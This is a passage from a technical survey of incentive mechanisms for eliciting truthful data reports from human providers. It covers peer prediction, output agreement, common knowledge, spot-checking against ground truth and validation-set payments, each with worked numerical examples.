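Side information can also let a provider gain more by lying than the stated ε allows, by violating an assumption behind the guarantee. Suppose a hospital knows that its patients' readings average a fifth of a standard deviation above everyone else's. Reporting them accurately raises its expected loss by about 0.0037, and it can avoid this increase by subtracting the difference from every record. The gain is about seven times the ε of 0.0005 and stays the same however many records the hospital has.

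The learned version of Correlated Agreement has a similar problem, because its ε covers only estimation errors. In the running example, with enough tasks, the rule becomes Dasgupta and Ghosh's. A provider with an assessment that is right 90 per cent of the time then does best by copying it for every item. She earns 0.154 per scored item without having to inspect, compared with 0.115 for honest inspection. More tasks make the estimates more accurate but don't reduce this gain of 0.038.

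An ε for a single liar also doesn't cover several providers lying together. If everyone submits the same number over and over, the Cramér–von Mises shares agree perfectly and every provider's loss is zero. Nobody can do better than zero, so this is an equilibrium, and it pays each provider slightly more than honesty does. If the number is the population's true midpoint, a provider who switches to honest data has a loss of about 0.25, more than 700 times her loss among honest peers. Shnayder and colleagues' version of ε does cover joint strategies, but only those based on the signal the buyer asked for, not on a shared cue such as the colour of the box.

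### An older objection and a remedy

Critics raised similar objections to approximate truthfulness in auction design. In 2007, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed designing auctions with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the outcome of a computation. If a bidder's report barely affects the price, she can gain little by lying about how much she would pay.

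Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, note that the same argument makes every report approximately best, so telling the truth may have no advantage over lying. They add that a lie can even be a dominant strategy and lead to a worse outcome for the designer. They also note that McSherry and Talwar give no method for choosing ε, even though a smaller ε makes the outcome less efficient.

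Their remedy is a lottery between two mechanisms. The designer usually uses the approximate one, but with a small probability she uses one designed without regard to her goals that leaves anyone who lies worse off. In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes and usually favours the pair that people seem to value most. Occasionally, it picks a pair at random and assigns each person to whichever of the two she claimed to prefer. A false ranking can then put her in the programme she likes less.

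If a lie gains at most ε under the first mechanism and loses at least $\delta$ under the second, honesty is strictly best when the probability $p$ of using the second satisfies

$$p\,\delta > (1-p)\,\varepsilon.$$

If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, using the second mechanism one time in a hundred is enough. But a data buyer who can't check any reports has trouble finding a suitable second mechanism, and in the second-opinion example none exists.

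### The case for approximate designs

Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, acknowledge the objection that any report is approximately best, but they describe what a designer gains by accepting a small ε. They consider a seller of software who must choose one price for $n$ buyers without knowing what they would pay. An exactly truthful auction falls short of the highest possible revenue by an amount of order $\sqrt{n}$. An auction based on differential privacy falls short by an amount of order $(\log n)/\varepsilon$, which is much smaller when $n$ is large. In the private auction, a group of $k$ colluding bidders can gain at most about $2k\varepsilon$, and the auction stays approximately truthful when the seller combines it with another such mechanism. Exactly truthful mechanisms generally have neither property.

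These advantages come from giving each report very little influence on the outcome. That suits an auction price, but a buyer of data wants a provider's pay to depend on the quality of her report. Pai and Roth suggest partially solving the problem in the auction by making bids binding, so that anyone who exaggerates may have to buy the software for more than it is worth to her. A provider who submits a false dataset faces no comparable penalty.

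A better defence of data markets is that small errors in a mechanism often create even smaller incentives to lie. With Liu and Chen's surrogate scores, the gain from the best lie shrinks roughly with the square of the designer's estimation error. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a congestion model where travellers report their preferred times only to the nearest slot. Halving the slot width reduces the upper bound on the gain from reporting a neighbouring slot by three quarters.

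Finding a profitable lie also takes work, and the profit can be tiny. Suppose a hospital already has 500 records and the buyer offers at most $100 under the unsupplemented Cramér–von Mises rule. Replacing the records with perfectly spaced invented values would gain the hospital about three cents, which is very unlikely to tempt anyone to falsify medical data. With the maximum payment still $100, larger samples make the gain even smaller. But this argument applies only to providers who already have the data. Someone with no records could submit 16 invented readings, receive the same $99.97 as an honest provider, and save the $5 it would cost to collect 500 real ones.

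A provider also needs to find a lie only once if the same lie works repeatedly. Reporting *g* after every favourable assessment gains her only 1.8 cents per item on average, but this adds up to $18 over a thousand items. She needs no mathematics to use the trick once somebody has explained it to her.

Some people also prefer to be honest even when lying would earn them more. Two thirds of the players who were paid a fixed fee in Gao and colleagues' Halloween experiment told the truth in every round, although they gained nothing by it. A provider who would give up 12 cents to avoid lying would stay honest in the second-opinion example. But a designer can't take this preference for granted. Shnayder and colleagues mention the concern that peer prediction could lead otherwise truthful people to misreport strategically. The lower rates of honesty in the Halloween experiment's peer-prediction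 games are consistent with this concern but don't prove it.

### What to report alongside ε

A designer should say whether her ε is the actual gain from the best lie or only an upper limit on it. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* defines the tightest ε as the most that any agent, with any private information, can gain from any false report. For data markets, that private information should include the side information that providers could plausibly have. The tightest ε is zero in the original running example and 0.025 once a provider may have read the assessment.

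A buyer would also need to know:

- how the gain compares with the cost of honest work, at the payments she will actually make;
- how often the best strategy departs from the truth, and how much this changes her estimate;
- how much a provider loses by telling the lies the buyer fears most, such as duplicating or inventing records;
- what providers earn if they all coordinate on something other than the truth.

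*Online Mechanism Design for Information Acquisition* shows that a designer can check ex-interim truthfulness by considering only lies that change the report for one signal at a time. With five signals, this reduces the number of strategies to check from 3,125 to 21. If the other providers are honest, the average gains from changing different signals' reports add up, so the designer can use the same 21 strategies to find the largest average gain from lying.

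*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* shows how to estimate an ex-ante ε, with stated confidence, from samples of agents' private information. Its method allows that information to be correlated, as it must be for peer prediction to work. But the samples have to contain what the agents know, and a buyer of unverifiable data sees only what the agents report. Agarwal and colleagues used existing crowdsourced labels in place of true signals. Labels that workers gave for a fixed fee, with no reason to lie, would be a reasonable substitute, but they wouldn't show what else the workers knew.

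## What can be had by asking for less than full honesty?

A designer who uses an ε-truthful rule still asks each provider for everything they observed and accepts that a provider may gain a little by lying. The designer can also ask for less by settling for what all the providers know, accepting a few lies when there are many providers, or letting the payment rule determine the cutoff between "good" and "bad".

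### Paying for what everyone knows

Under output agreement, two providers answer the same question, and both earn more the closer their answers $r_1$ and $r_2$ are. The designer chooses a measure of distance $d$ and a decreasing function $h$, and pays each provider $h(d(r_1, r_2))$. For example, two people who transcribe the same recording might each lose a cent for every letter on which they differ. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) uses the ESP Game, which works this way, to show that such a rule can miss what one player knows but the other may not. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because her partner may not know the name.

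To define what the rule elicits, Waggoner and Chen list all possible states of the world and give each provider a partition, which groups together the states she can't tell apart. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The common-knowledge partition is the finest partition that never splits any provider's group. Each of its groups can be built from a single state by repeatedly adding any state that some provider can't tell apart from one already in the group, until there are none left to add. If one provider can recognize dachshunds and the other can only tell dogs from other animals, they have common knowledge of whether an animal is a dog, but not of whether it is a dachshund.

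A strategy is specific to a partition if the provider answers correctly for someone who knows only which group of that partition contains the true state. For example, on 2 August a provider can answer as if she knew only that it was summer. She must then give the same answer on every summer day, and she can't answer as if it were spring. A truthful strategy is one that is specific to the provider's own partition.

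Theorem 5.2 shows that if a question has exactly one correct answer for each belief, output agreement has a strict equilibrium in which both providers answer from common knowledge. The proof assumes that the payment $h$ is strictly decreasing in the distance between the two reports. In every state, both providers can identify the same common-knowledge group. They share a prior, so they calculate the same correct answer from that group, and the distance between their reports is zero. A provider who reports anything else increases the distance and is paid less.

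The proof doesn't depend on the shared answer being correct. Two providers who both see the colour of the box also have a strict equilibrium in which they report the colour and earn just as much.

Common knowledge can also contain very little information. In the running example, a provider who sees *g* can't rule out that her peer saw *b*, and one who sees *b* can't rule out that her peer saw *g*, so all states end up in one group. The common-knowledge answer is then the prior, so the buyer learns nothing from the inspections.

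### Reasoning towards the wrong answer

Providers might start from truthful reports and then adjust them. Suppose the buyer asks two providers for the probability that the item is good and pays each $1 - (r_1 - r_2)^2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their reports. A provider's best reply is then the report she expects from her peer.

| Step | Report after seeing *g* | Report after seeing *b* |
|---|---|---|
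| Honest answers | 0.941 | 0.500 |
| Best reply to honest answers | 0.837 | 0.721 |
| Best reply to those replies | 0.810 | 0.779 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Waggoner and Chen prove that when the question asks for an average, this reasoning always leads to the common-knowledge answer, whichever provider starts. They find the result encouraging, but here each step removes about three quarters of the remaining information.

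When providers are asked for the most likely answer, the reasoning can lead to a worse outcome. The published example has three states. Here, providers can answer only that an item is good or bad, and each earns 1 if the answers match.

| State | Probability | Item | What the first provider learns | What the second provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Bad | State 1 | State 1 or 2 |
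| 2 | 0.35 | Good | State 2 or 3 | State 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Good | State 2 or 3 | State 3 |

The common-knowledge partition puts all three states in one group, so the common-knowledge answer is "good", which has probability 0.6. But suppose the second provider starts by answering honestly:

1. In states 1 and 2, the second provider thinks the item is bad with probability 0.53 and says "bad". In state 3, he says "good".
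2. In states 2 and 3, the first provider knows that the item is good. She also thinks that state 2 has probability 0.58, and there her peer says "bad". She therefore says "bad", as she does in state 1.
3. The second provider now faces someone who always says "bad", so he always says it too.

In state 3, both providers are certain the item is good, but both report that it is bad. Starting from the first provider's honest answers gives the same result.

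A longer chain of states makes the failure more extreme. Suppose there are 101 states, each very slightly less likely than the one before, and the item is bad only in the first. One provider can't tell state 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, the other can't tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5, and so on up the chain. The same reasoning extends "bad" to every state, although both providers know that the item is good about 98 per cent of the time.

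### When common knowledge is enough

Waggoner and Chen argue that asking for common knowledge suits many crowdsourcing tasks, because most workers know the answer and a buyer can't easily tell private insight from error. The buyer can also choose providers who share specialist knowledge. For example, two ornithologists who know they are paired with each other can both answer "woodcock".

The buyer loses anything that only one provider knows. Waggoner and Chen (2014) state that no mechanism can get answers based on knowledge finer than the providers' common knowledge unless it restricts the information structure. The reason is the case of an expert among uninformed peers, which also proves Theorem 3.5.

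Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, measured how little the game's labels can add. Players who saw an oak had little reason to type "oak", since "tree" or "green" was more likely to match. Of the images labelled "guy", 81 per cent were also labelled "man". The researchers wrote a program that never looked at the image and guessed the next label from those earlier players had agreed on. Over 205 games, it matched its human partner on 69 per cent of images, and on 81 per cent of those that already had a label.

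The researchers suggest awarding $-\log_2 p$ points for a match, where $p$ is the probability the program gave to that label. A label with a probability of 1/2 would earn 1 point, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 would earn 10. A player who is 90 per cent sure of matching on the first label would then prefer the second if she thought her chance of matching on it was above 9 per cent. This could encourage players to type "oak" if they suspect that their partners know trees, but it can't help a botanist whose partner never types the word. The researchers didn't test the scheme on players.

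### A few lies in a large crowd

*Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2017) also proposes paying more for agreement on rarer answers, but aims for honest signals from nearly everyone. It starts from an earlier rule called the peer truth serum. With two signals, *g* and *b*, the designer picks a number $R$ between 0 and 1. She pays $1/R$ if two providers both report *g*, $1/(1-R)$ if both report *b*, and nothing if they differ.

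If a provider expects an honest peer to report *g* with probability $x$, she expects $x/R$ from reporting *g* and $(1-x)/(1-R)$ from reporting *b*. Reporting *g* is better exactly when $x > R$. In the running example, $x$ is 0.765 after she observes *g* and 0.5 after she observes *b*, so honesty is a strict equilibrium if $R$ lies between them. If only 20 per cent of items are good, $R$ must lie between 0.235 and 0.5.

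No single $R$ works for both priors, and by the two-prior argument, neither does any other signal-only rule. Radanovic and Faltings call a designer's knowledge limited if no such rule is truthful under every belief she considers possible. They prove that when providers share a prior and their signals are independent given the truth, a range of suitable reference values always exists, for any number of signals, but the designer doesn't know where that range is.

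If a great many providers inspect the same item and arrive in small groups, she can look for it by experiment, using a different $R$ for each group.

| Value of $R$ | What the providers do | How often two reports differ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All report *g* | Never |
| Between 0.5 and 0.765 | Report honestly | 32 per cent of the time |
| Above 0.765 | All report *b* | Never |

Disagreement is highest when providers are honest, so the designer can use it to recognise a good $R$. If some providers answer at random, the other two rows also show some disagreement, but less than the honest row.

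The search is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate $R$ is a machine, and disagreement is the prize. The designer tries every candidate once. After that, she gives each new group the candidate with the highest value of

$$\text{average disagreement so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N}},$$

where $t$ is the number of groups so far and $N$ is how many of them had that candidate. The second term makes her return to candidates she has rarely tried, in case they were unlucky.

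In the running example, suppose she has ten evenly spaced candidates, from 0.05 to 0.95, and three of them make honesty an equilibrium. By this formula, she would use one of the seven bad candidates for roughly 800 of the first 10,000 groups, but for only about 1,800 of the first million. The share of affected groups falls from 8 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

Radanovic and Faltings define the dishonesty limit as the smallest expected number of dishonest reports in any equilibrium of any signal-only mechanism with limited knowledge. They prove that it grows in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of providers. The search achieves this rate. To see why a designer can't do better, suppose she must choose between two payment rules, each truthful under a different belief. The reports are random, so a few of them can't settle which belief is correct. A standard result about bandits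 is that any method that performs well in both cases must try the worse option a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, and here each of those tries produces some dishonest reports.

With $n$ providers, the difference between the reported and true shares of each signal therefore shrinks at least as fast as $(\log n)/n$. Radanovic and Faltings compare this with the Bayesian truth serum, which avoids the problem by asking every provider for an extra forecast.

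The theorem guarantees only that one equilibrium has so few lies. Providers could instead ignore the item and report *g* with probability $R$. Both reports then earn the same on average, so this is a weak equilibrium for every $R$. At $R = 0.55$, their reports differ 49.5 per cent of the time, more often than honest ones, and the designer would settle on a value that gives her no information about the item.

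Side information can also mean that no $R$ works. If providers have read private assessments that are right 90 per cent of the time, no cutoff separates those who saw *g* from those who saw *b*, but her search still returns an $R$.

### Impressions finer than the form allows

Some misreporting comes from the form of the report, as with the graders in the earlier example, who can only pass or fail an essay. Frongillo and colleagues study threshold strategies, in which a grader passes an essay if her impression $x$ is above some number $\tau$. In the example, the graders' threshold drifted from the one the teacher had announced.

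A rule that is truthful for two signals gives the right incentive to a grader who knows only that her impression was above $\tau$, but real graders know more than that. A grader whose impression is just above $\tau$ has almost the same beliefs about her peers as one whose impression is just below it. If beliefs change smoothly with the impression, the two graders expect almost the same pay as each other for any given report. The rule can therefore make one pass the essay and the other fail it only if a grader exactly at $\tau$ expects the same pay from either report. This condition determines where the threshold can be, whatever the teacher announces.

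In the example, where each impression has a shared and a personal component, suppose all graders use a threshold of 1, which fails 76 per cent of essays. A grader whose impression is exactly 1 sees a 66 per cent chance that a peer will fail the essay. Under output agreement she fails it, because 66 per cent is more than half, so the threshold rises. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule she passes it, because 66 per cent is less than the 76 per cent expected by chance, so the threshold falls.

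| Payment rule | A grader at the threshold is indifferent if | Best reply to a threshold of 1 | Where the threshold goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | She thinks a peer is equally likely to pass or fail the essay | 2 | Everyone passes everything or fails everything |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | She thinks a peer is as likely to fail this essay as any other | 0.27 | 0 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | Her forecast of a peer's report equals the forecast she expects a peer to make | 0.38 | 0 |

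The robust Bayesian truth serum is a version of Prelec's mechanism that works with as few as three providers. It moves another provider's forecast up or down depending on the grader's report, and pays the grader according to how well the altered forecast predicts a third provider's report.

Kong's determinant rule has the same condition as Dasgupta and Ghosh's if graders use one threshold for every essay, but a grader can gain by choosing her reports on four essays together. Suppose the first essay strikes her as extremely good, the next two as extremely bad and the last as only slightly bad. If the rule pairs the first essay with the second and the third with the fourth, her honest reports are pass, fail, fail, fail. Her reports on the second pair are identical, so her pay is certain to be zero. If she passes the last essay instead, she earns 1 whenever her peer passes it too, which happens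 about three times in ten, and she risks almost nothing.

The teacher has more choice of thresholds if graders' impressions fall into clear clusters, because few impressions are then near a boundary. With three well-separated clusters, Frongillo and colleagues find stable thresholds in both gaps, even under output agreement. But the teacher can't control how the impressions are distributed.

The teacher can give herself a choice of pass lines by asking for more grades than she needs and merging them afterwards, as Frongillo and colleagues suggest. In the example, suppose graders use four grades and the Correlated Agreement rule counts equal or neighbouring grades as a match. The boundaries between grades then settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. She can draw the pass line at any of these, which fails about 30, 50 or 70 per cent of essays. Counting only equal grades as a match works less well,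 because the boundaries collapse into one when graders are noisy.

### What the buyer can infer

The three approaches differ most in what the buyer gains from collecting more reports about the same item.

| What providers report | What one report tells the buyer | What many reports tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | What all the providers knew | Nothing more |
| Signals, with a few lies | Probably what one provider saw | How common each signal is |
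| Pass or fail, at a threshold the rule determines | Which side of the threshold one impression fell on | The item's quality, if she knows the threshold and the noise |

In the common-knowledge equilibrium, all providers give the same answer, so a thousand reports contain no more information than one. The buyer pays for the second report only to give the first provider an incentive.

With Radanovic and Faltings's method, she can't tell which individual reports are false, but their effect on the overall shares disappears as the crowd grows. She also knows which $R$ she used for each group, so once she has found the values that work, she can discard the other groups and most of the lies with them. The method suits a hotel with thousands of guests better than a hospital that holds the only copy of its records.

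Graders who settle on a threshold of zero accurately report whether their impression of an essay was above the median, which isn't what the teacher asked. With one grader per essay, that is all she learns. With many, she can recover her own standard from the share of graders who pass each essay. In the example, an essay whose shared component is 0.1 gets a pass from 54 per cent of graders, so she can pass every essay that does at least that well. To do this, she needs to know how much graders' impressions vary, and she must wait until the threshold has settled, because until then the same pass rate corresponds to a different quality from one batch of essays to the next.

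## How much ground truth restores honest reporting?

None of the designs so far compares a report with a trusted answer chosen by the buyer. A buyer who can find out the truth for some items can use better designs, in which shared cues do much less to undermine honest reporting.

Della Penna and Reid proved that a mechanism without trusted labels can fail to distinguish honest reports from a shared prejudice. They add that a small amount of gold-standard data (items whose labels the buyer trusts) is enough to distinguish them. In the running example, honest inspectors label 80 per cent of items correctly, while providers who report the colour of the box label half correctly. If the buyer tests 20 of a provider's items and requires at least 14 correct answers, an honest provider passes 91 per cent of the time and one who reports the colour passes 6 per cent of the time.

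Della Penna and Reid suggest that once the buyer has identified a few workers as honest or prejudiced, she can classify others without testing them, by how often they agree with those few. She can then use the newly classified workers to classify more. This works only if the workers' items overlap enough. They conclude that reporting the prejudice is then no longer an equilibrium and that telling the truth is a dominant strategy for informed workers, but they don't calculate how much gold data this takes.

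Counting correct answers is not always enough, because a provider who always says *g* is right about 80 per cent of items, exactly as often as an honest inspector. Della Penna and Reid's model does not include this strategy. A buyer who wants inspections has to pay for what an inspection adds beyond the obvious guess of *g*.

### How often must the buyer check?

Suppose the buyer asks for the probability that an item is good. After receiving the report, she checks the item with probability $p$. If she checks, she pays the Brier score times a scale factor $\lambda$; otherwise, she pays a flat fee.

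A provider who skips the inspection does best to report 0.8, which scores 0.840 on average. One who inspects reports 0.941 or 0.5 and averages 0.882. The signal is therefore worth 0.042 per checked item. If an inspection costs $c$, it pays for itself when

$$p \times \lambda \times 0.042 \geq c.$$

With a cost of 0.01 and a scale of 1, the buyer has to check about 24 per cent of items. The flat fee doesn't affect this percentage because the provider receives it whether or not she inspected.

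Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown derive the same condition for any payment on checked items. Let $Y_h$ be the average pay on a checked item for an honest inspector, and $Y_l$ the most that a provider can average there without effort. The lowest sufficient rate is

$$p = \frac{c}{Y_h - Y_l}.$$

A cue matters here only if it helps predict the truth, which would raise $Y_l$. Other providers' reports don't appear in the formula, so inspecting and reporting honestly is a dominant strategy above this rate.

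How often the buyer must check depends on how accurate her checks are. Suppose each check is a second inspection by a trusted employee who is right 80 per cent of the time. If she pays providers for predicting his report, the signal is worth only 0.015 and she has to check 66 per cent of items. If she knows his error rates, she can instead use Liu and Chen's surrogate scores, which bring the average value back to 0.042 and the rate back to 24 per cent.

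The buyer can also check fewer items and pay more for each one she checks. A ten-cent inspection requires $p\lambda$ to be at least $2.36, so she could check 24 per cent of items at $10 per unit of score, or 0.24 per cent at $1,000. The theory therefore sets no minimum share of items to check. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that the designer doesn't care how much she pays out, which suits grades and online badges better than cash. If $p\lambda$ stays the same, rarer checks leave a provider's average pay from checks unchanged but make it vary more.

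The Brier score is an expensive way to do this, at about $2.08 per report. If providers report only *g* or *b* and the buyer checks every report, she can pay 21 cents for a correct *g*, 83 cents for a correct *b* and nothing for a mistake. An honest provider then averages 27 cents, just enough to make the ten-cent inspection worthwhile. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needed 97 cents. If the buyer checks only a tenth of the items, she pays ten times as much for each correct report she checks, so the average stays at 27 cents.

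All this requires that providers can't tell which items the buyer will check. If they recognised the test items, they would inspect those and guess the rest.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also point to a peer-grading system used in a large class over three years. It rewarded students for agreeing with a teaching assistant's mark when there was one. Wright and two co-authors reported in 2015 that it worked well.

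### Do peer comparisons save checks?

A buyer who checks only some reports can pay for the rest with a flat fee or by peer prediction, which compares them with other providers' reports. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under a condition most known designs meet, peer prediction requires at least as many checks as the flat fee, even though the flat fee doesn't use those comparisons.

Suppose half the boxes are red, as before, and the buyer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for unchecked items. For checked items, she uses the same formula but replaces the peer's report with the truth.

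| What the provider does | Average pay, checked item | Average pay, unchecked item |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects honestly, as others do | 0.192 | 0.115 |
| Reports the colour, as others do | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inspects honestly while others report the colour | 0.192 | 0 |

With an inspection cost of 0.01 and a flat fee for unchecked items, the buyer needs to check about 5 per cent of items (0.01/0.192). With peer prediction, she has to check 68 per cent before universal honesty pays more than universal colour-reporting, and 74 per cent before colour-reporting stops being an equilibrium.

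The theorem requires that, if no items were checked and inspecting them took no effort, there would be an equilibrium in which everyone gives the effortless answer that would score best if items were checked. This equilibrium must pay every provider at least as much as honest reporting would. All the designs that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown tested against an evenly distributed cue meet this condition.

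To see why it is sufficient, let $Z_h$ be a provider's unchecked pay when everyone is honest and $Z_l$ her unchecked pay when everyone uses the effortless answer. Honesty pays at least as much as the effortless equilibrium only if

$$p(Y_h - Y_l) - c \geq (1-p)(Z_l - Z_h).$$

Under the condition, $Z_l$ is at least $Z_h$, so the right side can't be negative. The checks alone must therefore cover the cost of effort, which already requires the flat-fee rate. When $Z_l$ is strictly higher than $Z_h$, the checks must also offset the extra pay providers would get from coordinating.

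The buyer could instead try to break the equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort by persuading one provider to inspect while the others don't. That provider would lose the pay she gets for matching her peers when she isn't checked, or at best keep it. So the extra pay she expects from the checks must again at least cover the cost of her effort.

The theorem requires honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium, which is a high standard for peer prediction. If the buyer accepts honesty as one of several equilibria, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs no checks in this example, since honest providers earn 0.115 for an inspection that costs 0.01. Peer prediction therefore reduces the number of checks if the buyer is confident that providers won't coordinate on a cue. A buyer who wants protection against such coordination needs more checks with peer prediction than without it.

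The comparison also assumes that every report is equally likely to be checked. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a 2015 proposal by de Alfaro and co-authors that drops this assumption. It arranges students in a tree, where the teacher checks those at the top and each student below is rewarded by comparison with a student one layer up. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, honesty is the best response for each layer below, so honest reporting is the only equilibrium. With five students below each student, a three-layer tree would hold 31 students, and the teacher would need to check only one. The students must know which layer they are in, and the scheme treats them unequally.

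The buyer might also decide what to check after seeing the reports, an idea that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown leave for future work. In the running example, two honest providers agree on all 20 items only about once in 2,200 cases, while two who report the box colour always do. A buyer who checked only pairs that agreed on every item would therefore rarely check honest ones. Providers who knew this could sometimes disagree on purpose, so she would need a subtler test.

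### A validation set in place of other providers

For whole datasets, the equivalent of a spot check is a validation set that the buyer keeps hidden. Zheng, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, use it in the payment that Chen and colleagues based on other providers' data. A provider who submits dataset $D$ receives

$$\log p(T \mid D) - \log p(T),$$

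where $T$ is the validation set. The proof of truthfulness is the same as before, but it no longer needs the other providers to be honest, because their data don't affect the payment.

The buyer still needs a statistical model with a known prior for its parameter $\theta$. Zheng and colleagues make the calculation easier by showing that the payment equals

$$\log \frac{p(\eta \mid D)\; p(\eta \mid T)}{p(\eta)\; p(\eta \mid D, T)}$$

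for any single parameter value $\eta$ that the buyer cares to pick. In the coin example, take three heads and one tail as the provider's data, two heads as the validation set, and a bias of one half as $\eta$. The four densities give $1.25 \times 0.75 / (1 \times 0.656)$, or 1.43, whose logarithm is 0.357. This is the figure that the earlier formula gave after averaging over every possible bias. When the buyer has to approximate the densities by simulation, the saving can be large. In one test with five parallel simulations, the new formula took 3,130 steps to settle, and the old one hadn't settled after 20,000.

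A tiny validation set can be enough to make honesty the best choice on average, but it gives providers little reason to collect data. Suppose each record is a normal draw with variance 1 around an unknown mean, and the prior for the mean also has variance 1. A provider with $n$ honest records then averages

$$\frac12 \log \frac{(1+n)(1+m)}{1+n+m}$$

when the validation set has $m$ records. The table shows how much the buyer must pay per unit of score to make a provider's hundredth record worth collecting at a cost of one cent.

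| Records in the validation set | Pay per unit of score | Average pay for 100 honest records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $204 | $70 |
| 10 | $22 | $26 |
| 100 | $4.03 | $7.91 |
| 1,000 | $2.21 | $5.00 |

A validation set as large as the provider's file already gives about half the incentive that an unlimited one would, so collecting far more trusted data than that brings little benefit.

### Dividing the reward fairly

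Zheng and colleagues' payment does not depend on whether a dataset adds anything to the others. In a simulated example from Sim and colleagues, one source has 400 records, a second has 300 different records, and a third has 250 records that the first also holds. When the sources are valued separately, the third earns slightly more than the second (0.135 against 0.131), although all its records are duplicates.

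The proposed remedy is to pay each source its Shapley value, based on how well each combination of the sources' data predicts the validation set. The unique source then earns 0.049 and the redundant one 0.042.

This keeps honesty an equilibrium under three assumptions:

- All sources agree on the statistical model, the prior, and how each dataset relates to $\theta$.
- The validation set really comes from the distribution that the model gives it.
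- Each source believes that the others' submissions come from the distributions the model gives them.

A source's Shapley value adds up the differences between each group's score with the source's data and its score without them. The source can influence only the score with its data, which is a logarithmic score for a forecast based on the pooled data. If the others are honest, the source's real data make that forecast as good as it can be.

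Fairness weakens the guarantee, because honesty is now a source's best strategy only if the other sources are honest. In the experiments, for example, when one source submitted very noisy data, another could gain by submitting its own records several times to outweigh the noisy data.

But the validation set still protects the buyer from coordinated misreporting. The Shapley values add up to the score of the pooled data, and honest data maximise that score on average. If every hospital added the same invented pattern to its data, the pooled data would predict the validation set less well and the hospitals would have less to divide.

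### Why something must stay hidden

If a source knew everything that determined its reward, it could calculate the reward for every possible file and submit the one with the highest, whatever its real data were. Honesty could be best for every real dataset only if all files earned the same reward. This is why Sim and colleagues base the reward on something no source knows.

Payment by the number of records fails this test. So does payment by how much information the inputs provide about a model, or by the volume the inputs span. These last two measures rise when a source copies records, and they ignore the outputs, so a hospital could submit false diagnoses without being paid less.

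Sim and colleagues tested their payment rule on simulated data, heart-disease records, power-plant readings and images of blood cells. One source tried submitting half its records, tripling them, corrupting its inputs or outputs, and adding invented records. On the first three datasets, the source earned the most on average by reporting honestly, for every size of validation set they tried. Larger validation sets mainly made the rewards less variable.

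In a six-source test on the blood cell data, tripling the file earned slightly more than honest reporting, 1.167 against 1.160. Sim and colleagues explain that the model started out too uncertain, so the false confidence from the copies improved its predictions. In a simulated test with 20 sources, the two earned almost exactly the same. The penalty for copying was also tiny in the coin example, so a buyer who worries mainly about duplicates should look for them directly.

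### When the validation data are wrong

Errors in the validation set can make misreporting a provider's best choice. Suppose a provider has flipped a coin 40 times and seen 30 heads. The buyer checks the provider's file against one validation flip, but the buyer records such flips wrongly 30 per cent of the time and uses a model that doesn't allow for this.

The honest file implies a probability of 0.738 that the validation flip was heads. Because of the errors, the buyer's record will show heads with probability only 0.595. The honest provider loses 0.030 on average, so she would do better to submit nothing. If she knows about the errors, she can change six heads to tails, which lowers the forecast to exactly 0.595 and earns her 0.018.

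Sim and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to the outputs of their validation sets. With little noise, honest reporting still earned a source the most. With more noise, a source could do better by withholding half its records or corrupting them, because a less confident model lost less when the noisy outputs differed from its predictions. If the errors are random and the buyer knows their rate, she can include it in the model, and the proof of truthfulness applies again.

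### Using the sources' own data for validation

Some buyers can't obtain a validation set, for example because of privacy rules. Sim and colleagues offer them a version that splits each source's submission into a training part and a validation part. Each source's reward is the sum of its Shapley values on every validation part except its own. Without this exception, a source could raise its reward by adding invented records that only it can predict, and in the simulated data doing so earned a higher reward than honest reporting.

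The exception makes rewards somewhat less fair. Two sources that contribute equally can receive different rewards, because the buyer tests each on a slightly different set of validation parts. A source can also lower the others' rewards by submitting bad data, since those rewards depend on predicting it. In the experiments, when one source added mislabelled records, the other two earned less.

Splitting the data can also reward duplication. When half of each submission went to validation, tripling the simulated file with copies earned a higher reward than honest reporting, perhaps because the copies made up for the half that the model couldn't use. Sim and colleagues therefore recommend small validation parts. When a quarter of the data was set aside, honest reporting usually earned the most.

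Above all, the buyer loses the outside standard and is back to peer prediction, judging each source against what other sources submit. If hospitals all generated records from the same formula, they would predict one another's validation parts very well, and the buyer couldn't tell from the payments that the patients didn't exist.

### Truth pays for judgement, not for the signal

Even with perfect ground truth, a provider with side information won't report her raw signal. Because she is paid for accuracy, she will base her report on everything she knows.

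The provider whose *b* and favourable assessment cancel out believes with probability 0.8 that the item is good. Suppose the buyer asks only for *g* or *b*, converts the answers to probabilities of 0.941 and 0.5, and scores them against the truth with the Brier score. The provider then expects a score of 0.820 for reporting *g* and 0.750 for reporting *b*. She gains 0.070 by misreporting her signal, compared with 0.025 under the original peer-prediction rule.

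If the buyer asks for a probability, the provider honestly reports 0.8. That is the best single forecast, but it can mislead a buyer who combines several. Suppose three providers have read the same favourable assessment and all see *b*. Each reports 0.8, the same as the prior. A buyer who doesn't know about the assessment concludes that the inspections gave no information and leaves her estimate at 0.8. But the three bad inspections outweigh the assessment, and the item is good with probability 0.2.

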